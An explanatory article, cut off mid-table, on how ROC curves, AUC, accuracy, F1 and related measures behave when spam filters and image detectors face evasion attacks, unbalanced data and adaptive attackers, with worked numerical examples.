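# ROC curves and AUC as measures of classifiers under attack, on unbalanced data and with more than two classes

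## Scores, thresholds and attackers: the background

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how many true cases the classifier catches and how many false alarms it raises at every level of strictness. The area under that curve, the AUC, summarizes the curve as a single number. Both are standard tools for comparing classifiers, and security engineers use them for spam filters, intrusion detection and fraud detection.

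Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, pointed out that computer security had borrowed its evaluation methods from fields in which nobody was trying to defeat the classifier. A spammer who learns that a filter blocks certain words will stop using them, after which the filter's measured performance no longer applies to the spam it receives.

### From input to decision

Most classifiers first compute a numerical score for each input. A higher score means that the input is more likely to belong to the positive class, which is the class the designers want to find and usually the rare or malicious one. Everything else is negative. Somebody has to pick a threshold, and the classifier labels an input positive if its score is at or above that threshold and negative otherwise. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, write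 this rule as f(x) ≥ τ, where f(x) is the score of image x and τ (tau) is the threshold.

The score is often an estimated probability, but any number that ranks the inputs will do. *Evaluating a classifier*, a course page from the Swiss university EPFL, stresses that the threshold is a choice. Many programs use 0.5 as the threshold by default, which makes sense only if the scores behave like probabilities.

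Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a detector of tampered images on one attack method and tested it on a weak version of another, using equal numbers of clean and tampered images. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector labelled nearly everything clean and was right 50.4% of the time, close to chance. Yet about 99% of the clean images scored 0.001 or less, and over 99% of the tampered ones scored higher. With a threshold of 0.001, the same detector would have been right more than 99% of the time.

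Designers of detectors often set the threshold using only negatives. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, score 200 untampered images and place the threshold at a chosen percentile of those scores. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses clean images in the same way, with a target of 2% false alarms. Because the method uses no examples of attacks, it works for defenders who have none, but it can't show how many attacks will score above the threshold.

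### The table of outcomes

With a threshold in place, each input falls into one of four cells. Take an invented filter that receives 1,000 emails, 200 of them spam:

| | Filter labels it spam | Filter labels it legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (positive) | 180 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
| Legitimate (negative) | 16 false positives (FP) | 784 true negatives (TN) | 800 |

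Six measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of positives that the classifier labels positive | TP / (TP + FN) | 180 / 200 = 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of negatives that the classifier labels positive | FP / (FP + TN) | 16 / 800 = 2% |
| Precision | Share of positive labels that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 180 / 196 = 91.8% |
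| Prevalence | Share of positives among all inputs | (TP + FN) / total | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are correct | (TP + TN) / total | 964 / 1,000 = 96.4% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and TPR | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 360 / 396 = 90.9% |

Machine learning papers often call the TPR "recall", security papers call it the "detection rate", and prevalence is also called the "base rate". F1 is low whenever precision or TPR is low, and it ignores true negatives.

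The TPR uses only the top row of the table of counts, and the FPR uses only the bottom row. The ROC curve plots these two rates against each other. Precision, accuracy and F1 use both rows, so they also depend on how many positives and negatives are in the data.

### What the attacker can change

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks on a classifier in use from attacks on its training data. This report covers evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it.

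In spam filtering the attacker normally controls only one class, because spammers can rewrite their own messages but not anybody else's. An old and simple method is the "good word" attack, which pads a spam message with words typical of legitimate mail. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) simulated it in *Adversarial classification* on a public set of 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and allowed the attacker to add at most one word to each message. Even so, the standard filter they tested missed a large share of the altered spam. Its FPR stayed the same, because the legitimate mail had not changed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a fairly small number of good words let through around half of the spam that a filter had been blocking. In the invented example, that would move 90 emails from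 the true positives to the false negatives.

Other attackers may want to alter examples from both classes. Someone might add noise to a genuine photograph so that a detector flags it as AI-generated and people stop believing it. Eddoubi and colleagues made this broader assumption in their benchmark and altered all 24,000 source images, 4,800 real and 19,200 generated. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) alters only the fake images, arguing that this is closer to practice. Results from the two designs are not directly comparable, because at a fixed threshold an attack can raise the number of false alarms only if it alters real images.

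An attacker can also change how often attacks occur without altering any input. Cárdenas and Baras analyse this case as a game, using the example of a poor intrusion detector with a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 50%. If the operator always acts on its alarms, the probability of a wrong decision is 0.5 − 0.25p, where p is the prevalence of attacks. If the operator always ignores them, the probability is p. An attacker who knows which policy the operator follows can choose the p that maximises the error rate. The operator's best policy is to follow the alarms with probability 4/5 and ignore them with probability 1/5, which gives an error rate of 40% at every value of p, the lowest that any policy can guarantee.

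The next table shows how the invented filter performs against each of the three kinds of attacker. In the third column, the attacker has also raised the false alarms from 16 to 40. In the last column, the spammer sends 20 messages instead of 200 and alters none of them.

| | No attack | Spam altered | Both classes altered | Spam less frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 45% | 45% | 90% |
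| FPR | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Precision | 91.8% | 84.9% | 69.2% | 52.9% |
| Prevalence | 20% | 20% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| F1 | 90.9% | 58.8% | 54.5% | 66.7% |

When spam becomes less frequent, the accuracy goes up even though almost half of the filter's alarms are now false.

Evaluations also have to limit how much the attacker may change an input, because a spammer who replaced the whole message with a friendly letter would get past any filter but would no longer be advertising anything. This perturbation limit is often written ε (epsilon). For images, it usually applies to each pixel value, so ε = 8/255 means that each value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For email, it can be the maximum number of added words.

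Researchers study small limits for images. Eddoubi and colleagues use 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, 3/255 or 4/255 was generally enough to lower three detectors' AUC to 0.5, the level of random guessing, or below. Pixel limits do not apply in every field. NIST notes that in cybersecurity the altered input must still follow the rules of its application, and methods designed for images often produce network traffic that could not exist.

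Cárdenas and Baras distinguish attackers who want to make the evaluation metric as bad as possible from attackers with goals of their own. Spammers mostly belong to the second group, because they want their mail delivered and don't care about the filter's error rate as such. A test for the greatest possible damage to a metric may therefore overstate the damage real attackers would do. Assuming the worst is still safer when the attackers' goals are unknown.

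### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute how the model's output responds to a small change in each pixel. The attacker then shifts all the pixels in the harmful direction and repeats the process, keeping the total change within the perturbation limit.

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model and typically can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Some systems return the score, which lets the attacker see whether each small change helped. Others return only the final label, so the attacker has to find by trial and error where it changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to succeed. Attackers can also build a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it and send the results to the real target, in the hope that both models make the same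 mistakes. Researchers used a substitute model to get past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint.

White-box attacks can be much stronger than attacks made through a substitute model. Sterneck and colleagues attacked an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on clean test images. A white-box attack cut its accuracy to 0.21%, while the same attack through a substitute model cut it to 40.42%. Actual attackers often use cruder methods than either. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had manipulated with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. White-box tests are still worth running because they measure a system against the worst case.

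Attackers also differ in whether they adapt to the defence, and this may matter more when interpreting published results. A non-adaptive attacker reuses known attacks, while an adaptive one studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it. NIST observes that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke them. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images, and another defeated thirteen defences of various kinds.

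Sterneck and colleagues tested the same type of detector both ways. Against an attacker who knew about the image classifier but not the detector, its AUC was 1.0 in many tests, which means it separated clean and altered images perfectly. Against an attacker who also targeted the detector, the AUC fell to 0 in some cases, which means every altered image scored lower than every clean one. This adaptive attacker was unusually powerful because it could also overwrite values inside the network on their way to the detector, which the researchers concede would be much harder in practice.

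Many papers also report results on "unseen" attacks, meaning methods absent from the detector's training data. This is a useful test of how well a detector generalises, but those methods were not designed to evade this particular detector, so a good result is weak evidence that it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

### Two settings for the same curve

Researchers draw ROC curves for security systems in two different situations, and the word "positive" means something different in each.

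In one setting, attackers tamper with the inputs of an ordinary classifier. Spam filtering is the oldest example, and published attacks on simple filters go back to 2004. The positives are spam messages, whether or not anybody has altered them to get past the filter. An evaluation compares the filter's performance on unaltered mail with its performance after the attack. Hotoğlu and colleagues tested six deep-learning filters this way, using changes to characters, words and whole sentences, as well as paragraphs written by AI. In an earlier study that they review, small changes to characters reduced a classifier's accuracy on a set of emails from 99% to 40%.

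In the other situation, the attacks are the positives. Suppose an attacker adds faint noise to a picture of a ship so that an image classifier assigns it to another class. A second model, the detector, estimates whether somebody has tampered with the picture. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) describe such a detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. It uses a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each image with a fixed list of general descriptions. It then summarises the pattern of matches, how far it departs from that of clean images, and how much it shifts when the image changes slightly. A small neural network turns this summary into a score, and a higher score means that tampering is more likely.

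Such a detector has no ROC curve "before the attack", because without attacks there are no positives. It has a separate curve for each attack method tested, and a high AUC on one method may not mean a high AUC on another. An attacker who adapts to the detector has to alter the image so that it fools the classifier and also gets a low score from the detector, which makes the detector a classifier under attack too. Vashagh and Razavi-Far therefore test their detector against attacks aimed at it, as well as against known and unseen attacks.

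The terms "detector" and "accuracy" can both mislead. Detectors of AI-generated images belong with spam filters, because their positives are generated images, whether or not an attacker has also tampered with them. When a detector screens inputs for an image classifier, "accuracy" can refer to either model or to both together. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses "binary detection accuracy" for the share of inputs that the detector correctly labels clean or altered. Moitra and colleagues use "accuracy" for the share of untampered images that the detector lets through and the classifier labels correctly. A detector that never raised an alarm would get the highest possible accuracy by this second definition, even though it would miss every attack.

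## How a ROC curve is built and what its area means

### From radar to machine learning

The name "receiver operating characteristic" comes from radar. A radar operator has to decide whether the fluctuating voltage from a receiver contains the echo of an aircraft or only noise. With the same equipment, an operator who sounds the alarm at weaker signals catches more aircraft but also raises more false alarms. Popular histories date the curve to 1941, but Acoustics Today (2021) places the origin of the mathematical theory at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group in the 1950s. There Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, worked out how an observer should tell noise alone from a signal mixed with noise.

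Psychologists at Michigan, including David Green and John Swets, applied the theory to people trying to hear faint sounds. In its award profile *John Swets*, the Association for Psychological Science credits Swets with borrowing the idea from wartime radar experts and adapting it to human decisions, and eventually to medical diagnosis.

Medicine has the same problem as radar, because two radiologists who see equally well may differ in how readily they call a scan abnormal. McNeil, Weber and Harrison (1977), in *Use of signal detection theory in examining the results of a contrast examination*, applied the curve to X-ray images of the lymph system in patients with Hodgkin's disease. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, argued that accuracy and a single pair of error rates are both limited measures of diagnostic performance. Radiologists soon began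 quoting the area under the curve without clearly understanding what it meant. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, gave the explanation that most fields now use.

Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*, compared six learning algorithms on six medical data sets and recommended AUC over accuracy as a single-number measure of performance. Tom Fawcett's 2006 tutorial, *An Introduction to ROC Analysis*, became a common reference for the method in machine learning.

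### Building a curve from ten examples

Suppose a classifier has scored ten examples, three positive (P) and seven negative (N). From the highest score to the lowest, their true classes are:

P P N N N N N N P N

The curve starts at a threshold so high that the classifier labels nothing positive, and is traced by lowering the threshold past one example at a time. Provost and Fawcett's short algorithm for this, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, sorts the examples by score, goes down the list keeping a running count of positives and negatives, and plots a point each time the score changes. The scores in the table are invented.

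| Threshold | Example added | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | 0/3 | 0/7 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | P | 1/3 | 0/7 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | P | 2/3 | 0/7 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | N | 2/3 | 1/7 | 0.8 |
| 0.70 | N | 2/3 | 2/7 | 0.7 |
| 0.60 | N | 2/3 | 3/7 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | N | 2/3 | 4/7 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | N | 2/3 | 5/7 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | N | 2/3 | 6/7 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | P | 3/3 | 6/7 | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | N | 3/3 | 7/7 | 0.3 |

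These points form a staircase when plotted with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. Each positive moves the curve up by one third, and each negative moves it right by one seventh. The curve first rises to two thirds, then runs flat past six negatives, rises to 1 at the last positive and ends in the upper right corner.

Every ROC curve starts at (0, 0), where the classifier labels every example negative, and ends at (1, 1), where it labels every example positive. A perfect classifier reaches the upper left corner, (0, 1). Random guessing falls on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where TPR equals FPR.

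Each row of the table is a possible operating point with its own accuracy. With the threshold at 0.80, just after the third example, the classifier gets eight of the ten examples right. At the customary threshold of 0.5, it gets five right. The curve includes all eleven rows, so it doesn't depend on which threshold someone chooses.

### The area as a share of pairs

Three positives and seven negatives make 21 pairs of one positive and one negative. A pair is in the right order if the positive has the higher score. The top two positives each outscore all seven negatives, which makes 14 correctly ordered pairs, and the third outscores one negative, which makes 15. The fraction of pairs in the right order is therefore 15/21, or 0.714.

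The area under the staircase is also 15/21. It consists of seven columns, one for each negative, each 1/7 wide. Six columns are 2/3 high and the last is 1 high, so the area is 6 × 1/7 × 2/3 + 1/7 × 1 = 15/21.

This holds for any ranking. Call the number of positives m and the number of negatives n. Each negative adds a column of width 1/n. The column's height is the TPR that the curve has reached by then, which is the share of positives that score higher than this negative. Adding up the columns therefore counts, for every negative, the positives above it, and divides the total by m × n:

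AUC = (number of correctly ordered pairs) / (m × n)

With smooth distributions of scores, the sum becomes an integral. Let S⁺ be the score of a random positive, S⁻ the score of a random negative, and f⁻ the probability density of the negative scores. Lowering the threshold past t by a small step dt raises the FPR by f⁻(t) dt, and the curve's height there is P(S⁺ > t). Hence

AUC = ∫ P(S⁺ > t) f⁻(t) dt = P(S⁺ > S⁻)

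The AUC is thus the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The derivation makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution, which Hanley and McNeil regard as its most important feature. They credit Green and Swets with the result, and the psychologist Donald Bamber with recognising that an existing statistical test uses the same count. This is the Mann-Whitney or Wilcoxon test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another.

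The AUC is calculated from pairs of positive and negative examples, so a single example has no AUC, which complicates training. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that a direct approach needs positives and negatives at the same time and has to process m × n pairs. In *DRAUC*, a method for training classifiers to keep a high AUC when the data shift, they reformulate the problem so that a program can handle one example at a time.

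#### Ties

A classifier may give a positive and a negative the same score. Hanley and McNeil count a correctly ordered pair as 1, a wrongly ordered pair as 0 and a tie as 1/2. Suppose the eighth and ninth examples in the list, a negative and a positive, had equal scores. The pair counts would then add up to 15.5, and the AUC would be 0.738. Both examples would cross the threshold together, so the curve would move up and right in one diagonal step, and the triangle under that step would have the area of half a pair.

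A program that leaves tied examples in the order of the data file can report the wrong AUC. If a classifier gives every example the same score and the file lists the positives first, the program reports a perfect AUC of 1, when the correct value is 0.5.

Ties are common when people do the scoring. Hanley and McNeil use the ratings of one reader who judged 109 CT scans on a scale from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal):

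| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scans | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 58 |
| Abnormal scans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 51 |

If only a rating of 5 counts as positive, the TPR is 33/51, or 65%, and the FPR is 2/58, or 3%. If ratings of 4 and 5 both count, the rates are 86% and 22%. Of the 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs, the reader put 2,487 in the right order and tied 310. Each tie counts as half, so the total is 2,487 + 155 = 2,642 and the AUC is 2,642/2,958, or 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same data has an area of 0.911. The first area is smaller because five ratings give only four points between the ends of the curve, and the straight lines joining them cut off a little of the area.

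#### Sampling error

An AUC measured on a sample is an estimate. Hanley and McNeil give its standard error (SE), writing A for the AUC:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. Bradley approximates them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A). For the CT scans the standard error is 0.032. For the ten examples the approximation gives 0.20, so their AUC of 0.714 could come from anything between a useless classifier and a nearly perfect one.

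Adding more negatives would hardly reduce the standard error. With the same AUC and three positives, it would still be about 0.17 even if the supply of negatives were unlimited. This matters in security, where testers often have millions of harmless inputs and only a few real attacks.

### Changing the scale of the scores

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function, keeps every pair in the same order, because g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b. Examples of g include doubling and, for scores above zero, squaring or taking the logarithm. The ROC curve also stays the same, because a threshold of g(t) on the new scores selects the same examples as a threshold of t on the old ones.

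Decisions at a fixed threshold can change a lot even when the AUC does not. Squaring the ten scores turns 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 into 0.90, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of examples the classifier labels positive falls from six to three. Its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while its AUC stays at 0.714.

The AUC therefore doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether examples with a score of 0.9 really are positive 90% of the time. Dividing all scores by 1,000 would ruin a good classifier's calibration but leave its AUC unchanged. The AUC also doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The tampering detector that Sterneck and colleagues tested did no better than chance at a threshold of 0.5, but it would have had an AUC close to 1. The operator still has to find a good threshold, even when a high AUC shows that one exists.

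The guarantee holds only when the same function applies to every example's score. An attacker who lowers the scores of some positives but no negatives changes the order of pairs, and therefore the AUC.

AUC can also change when a transformation merges different scores, as rounding does. The extreme case is replacing each score with the predicted label, 1 or 0. The curve then has a single point between its ends, and its area is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. For the ten examples at a threshold of 0.80, that is (2/3 + 6/7)/2 = 0.762, which is higher than the AUC of the original scores. Researchers who mistakenly pass predicted labels to an AUC function may therefore get a value that is too low or too high and that varies with the threshold.

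### AUC below 0.5

An AUC below 0.5 means the classifier puts more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one. Reversing the ranking reverses every pair, so an AUC of 0.2 becomes 0.8. Values far below 0.5 on ordinary data usually point to a mistake, such as swapped class labels or a score for which lower means more suspicious.

An AUC slightly below 0.5 is often due to chance. In Bradley's comparison, the decision-tree program C4.5 had an AUC of 48.7% when predicting which of 113 patients would bleed heavily after heart surgery. By the formula above, the standard error for a sample of this size is about six percentage points, so the tree was indistinguishable from guessing. Its accuracy was 71.7%, but 25% of the patients bled heavily, so predicting "no heavy bleeding" for everyone would have been right about 75% of the time. Bradley attributes the result to over-pruning, meaning the program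 had cut the tree back so far that it very rarely predicted heavy bleeding.

When an attack has pushed the AUC below 0.5, reversing the scores is a poor remedy, because it would help with the altered positives but give the unaltered ones the lowest scores.

### Equal areas, different curves

A classifier whose curve lies above another's at every FPR has the larger area and is the better choice for any use. Often the curves cross, and then comparing the areas isn't enough to choose between the classifiers.

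Provost and Fawcett discuss rankings of 100 cases, half of them positive. One ranking function recognises 20 of the positives by a telltale feature and puts them at the top. If it orders the remaining 80 cases at random, its curve rises vertically to a TPR of 40% and then follows a straight line to the upper right corner. A mirror-image function would recognise 20 of the negatives, put them at the bottom and order the rest at random. Its curve would follow a straight line from the origin to a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 60%, and then stay flat.

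The function that recognises positives and its mirror image both have an AUC of 0.70. At an FPR of 5%, the first has a TPR of 43% and the second has 8%. At an FPR of 60%, the first has 76% and the second has 100%. The curves cross at an FPR of 37.5%. A spam filter has to operate at a much lower FPR than that, where only the first function is useful. A first-stage screen that passes suspicious cases on to a more careful check might operate at a higher one.

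Bradley recommends AUC for general comparisons but advises against using it to choose a classifier for a particular application. For that he prefers the Neyman-Pearson method, which fixes one rate at the level the application requires, such as a maximum FPR, and selects the classifier and threshold with the best value of the other rate. Provost and Fawcett show three classifiers, each best at a different FPR limit. Some researchers instead measure the partial AUC, which is the area under the curve over only the relevant range of FPRs.

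### Costs and the convex hull

Choosing an operating point means weighing missed positives against false alarms. Provost and Fawcett calculate the expected cost per example as

cost = p × (1 − TPR) × c_miss + (1 − p) × FPR × c_alarm

where p is the prevalence, c_miss is the cost of missing a positive and c_alarm is the cost of a false alarm. All points with the same cost lie on a straight line on the ROC graph, and its slope is

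slope = (c_alarm × (1 − p)) / (c_miss × p)

Lines nearer the upper left corner have lower costs. The best operating point is where a line of the right slope, slid down from that corner, first touches the curve. A steep line touches near the lower left, where the classifier is strict, and a shallow one touches near the upper right, where it is lenient. Provost and Fawcett give the example of five negatives for every positive. The slope is then 5 if both errors cost the same, and 1/5 if a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, which may be realistic for fraud. An attacker who simply attacks less often changes the slope, and therefore the best threshold, but not the curve.

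A sliding line always touches the curve first at a point on its convex hull, the shape a string would take if stretched over the curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the hull, in the curve's dents, never give the lowest cost, whatever the prevalence and the costs of errors. One hull can cover several classifiers. In an example with four classifiers, Provost and Fawcett discard two because neither has a point on the hull.

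For the ten examples, the hull runs from (0, 0) to (0, 2/3), then to (6/7, 1) and (1, 1). This leaves two useful thresholds, 0.90, with one miss and no false alarms, and 0.20, with no misses and six false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.20 is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than six false alarms. The thresholds in between, including 0.80, are never the best.

An operator can reach a point on the hull between two thresholds by choosing between them at random for each input. If a fair coin decides between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.20, the FPR is 3/7 and the TPR is 5/6 on average. A fixed threshold of 0.60 has the same FPR but a TPR of only 2/3. The area under the hull is 0.857, compared with 0.714 under the staircase. With only ten examples, much of that gain is probably luck, because the position of one positive determines most of the hull.

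Exact costs are rarely available, so Provost and Fawcett also work with ranges. If there are five negatives per positive, each false alarm costs $10 to $20 and each miss costs $200 to $250, the slope lies between 1/5 and 1/2. In their example, a single classifier is best over that whole range. When the slope could lie anywhere between 1/2 and 3, a wider range, three classifiers are each best for part of it, and the operator needs better information about costs before choosing.

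### A model with two bell curves

A smooth model of the scores is easier to calculate with than ten individual examples. The standard model assumes that the scores of each class follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In this example, the negatives have a mean of 0, the positives have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At a threshold t,

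FPR = Φ(−t) and TPR = Φ(2 − t)

The AUC follows from the pair rule. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score is also normal, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The probability that it is above zero is

AUC = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 0.921

A classifier with an AUC of 0.921 can still miss most positives when few false alarms are allowed. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of negatives has to set the threshold at 2.33, which is above the average score of the positives, and the TPR is then 0.37. At an FPR of 5%, the TPR is 0.64.

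The next table adds a second model with the same AUC. Its scores for negatives have the same distribution as the first model's, but its scores for positives have a mean of 3.16 and a larger standard deviation of 2.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR, positives with standard deviation 1 | TPR, positives with standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 66% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 64% | 78% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 76% | 83% |
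| 1.00 | 16% | 84% | 86% |
| 0.00 | 50% | 98% | 94% |

The two curves cross at an FPR of about 20%. At an FPR of 1%, the classifier with the more varied positives detects nearly twice as many positives as the other, but the AUC does not show this difference.

In the model with equal spreads, the slope of the ROC curve at threshold t is the density of positives at t divided by the density of negatives, which equals e^(2t − 2). The best threshold is where this slope equals that of the cost lines. With five negatives per positive and equal costs, the cost lines have a slope of 5, which gives a threshold of 1.80, an FPR of 3.6% and a TPR of 58%. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, with the same class ratio, the slope is 1/5, and the best threshold for the same classifier, with the same AUC, is 0.20, which gives an FPR of 42% and a TPR of 96%.

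Real scores seldom form bell curves. Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis of Quantitative Diagnostic Tests*, examine the concern that the model distorts estimates of accuracy when the data do not fit it. Because the ROC curve depends only on ranks, the raw scores can have any shape as long as some increasing transformation turns both distributions into bell curves. Hanley and McNeil report that data from medical imaging and from experiments on perception fit the model reasonably well. Bradley found that data from decision trees did not, since their curves had dips and peaks, and he calculated the area directly from the measured points.

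## When AUC is preferred to accuracy or F1, and when it is not

The ROC curve covers every possible threshold, but a deployed filter uses only one. Accuracy and F1 measure the filter's decisions at that threshold, while AUC measures how well its scores rank positive examples above negative ones.

| Measure | Question it answers | Needs a threshold? | Changes with prevalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all decisions is correct? | Yes | Yes |
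| F1 | How closely do the examples labelled positive match the true positives? | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | What share of decisions is correct if both classes count equally? | Yes | No |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | How strongly do the decisions correlate with the true classes? | Yes | Yes |
| AUC | How often does a random positive score higher than a random negative? | No | No |

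AUC is useful for comparing models when nobody yet knows the threshold, the costs of errors or the prevalence. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*) give the examples of a medical test for clinics with different patients and a credit score for use in different economic conditions. Each clinic or bank may need its own threshold. Once the threshold is known, Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend measures calculated from the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

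AUC also suits some tasks whose output is a ranking. Ling, Huang and Zhang, in *AUC* (2003), mention direct marketing, where a company contacts the most promising customers first. Cortes and Mohri, in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization* (2003), mention search engines, whose users look at only the top fifty or so of several thousand documents. Search engines are a weaker example, because a wrongly ordered pair at the bottom of the list lowers the AUC as much as one at the top.

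### An attack at 1% prevalence

Suppose a filter screens 10,000 messages, 100 of them malicious, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01. It catches 90 malicious messages and raises 99 false alarms. The attackers then rewrite their messages so that none reaches the threshold. The last column of the table shows a filter that never raises an alarm.

| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack | No alarms at all |
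|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 0.65 | −0.01 | undefined (0/0) |

After the attack, the filter no longer catches anything, but its accuracy falls by less than one percentage point because legitimate messages make up 99% of the total and the attack doesn't affect them. A filter that never raises an alarm is slightly more accurate than the working one. F1 falls to 0 because there are no true positives left.

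The effect on the AUC depends on how far the scores fell. Every positive above the threshold outscores every negative below it, so at least TPR × (1 − FPR) of the pairs are in the right order. Every positive below the threshold scores lower than every false alarm, so at least (1 − TPR) × FPR of the pairs are in the wrong order. Hence

TPR × (1 − FPR) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TPR) × FPR

The AUC is between 0.891 and 0.999 before the attack and can be anywhere between 0 and 0.99 afterwards. If the attackers push their messages only just below the threshold, the AUC stays high and can rise while accuracy falls.

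### F1 and the alternatives at different prevalences

Writing p for the prevalence, the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2p × TPR / [p × TPR + p + (1 − p) × FPR]

The next table uses a filter with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 throughout. Only the mix of inputs changes.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | F1 | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.925 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.945 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.925 |
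| 1% | 0.950 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.925 |

Out of 10,000 inputs, the filter catches 4,500 attacks and raises 250 false alarms when half of the inputs are attacks. When 1% are attacks, it catches 90 and raises 495 false alarms. A filter with an F1 of 0.92 on a test set that is half attacks can therefore have an F1 of 0.26 in use. F1 values from test sets with different proportions of attacks are not comparable.

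F1 ignores true negatives because neither precision nor TPR uses them. With 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 99 false positives, F1 is 0.62 whether the filter correctly passed 9,801 messages or ten million. This is useful when nobody can count the true negatives, such as the web pages that a search engine rightly leaves out. It also makes F1 depend on which class is called positive. In the example with 1% prevalence, treating legitimate mail as the positive class would raise F1 from 0.62 to 0.99. The swap doesn't change accuracy, balanced accuracy or MCC, and it doesn't change AUC if the scores are also reversed.

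Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares that the classifier gets right in each class. It equals (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, which is also the area under a ROC curve drawn from predicted labels. It weights both classes equally, so one percentage point of TPR counts as much as one point of FPR. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are attacks, one missed attack counts as much as 99 false alarms, a trade-off few operators would accept.

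The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true labels:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for perfect decisions, 0 for decisions unrelated to the truth and −1 if every decision is wrong. It uses all four counts, but it still falls from 0.85 to 0.36 in the table above as positives become rarer.

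In the preprint *Why ROC-AUC Alone Is Insufficient for Highly Imbalanced Data*, Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2025) recommend MCC and F2 as the main measures for rare classes. F2 is a version of F1 that weights TPR more than precision. They tested 20 combinations of classifier and resampling method on each of three data sets with 0.17% to about 3% positives, and found that even poor combinations often had a high AUC. Part of their explanation is wrong. They write that comparisons between pairs of negatives overwhelm the AUC, but every pair in the AUC has one positive and one negative.

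### Why minimising errors need not maximise AUC

One classifier can have higher accuracy than another but lower AUC, even when the classes are equal in size. In an example from Ling and colleagues, two classifiers each rank five positives (P) and five negatives (N) and label the top five positive. The table lists each classifier's ranking from highest score to lowest.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Accuracy | AUC |
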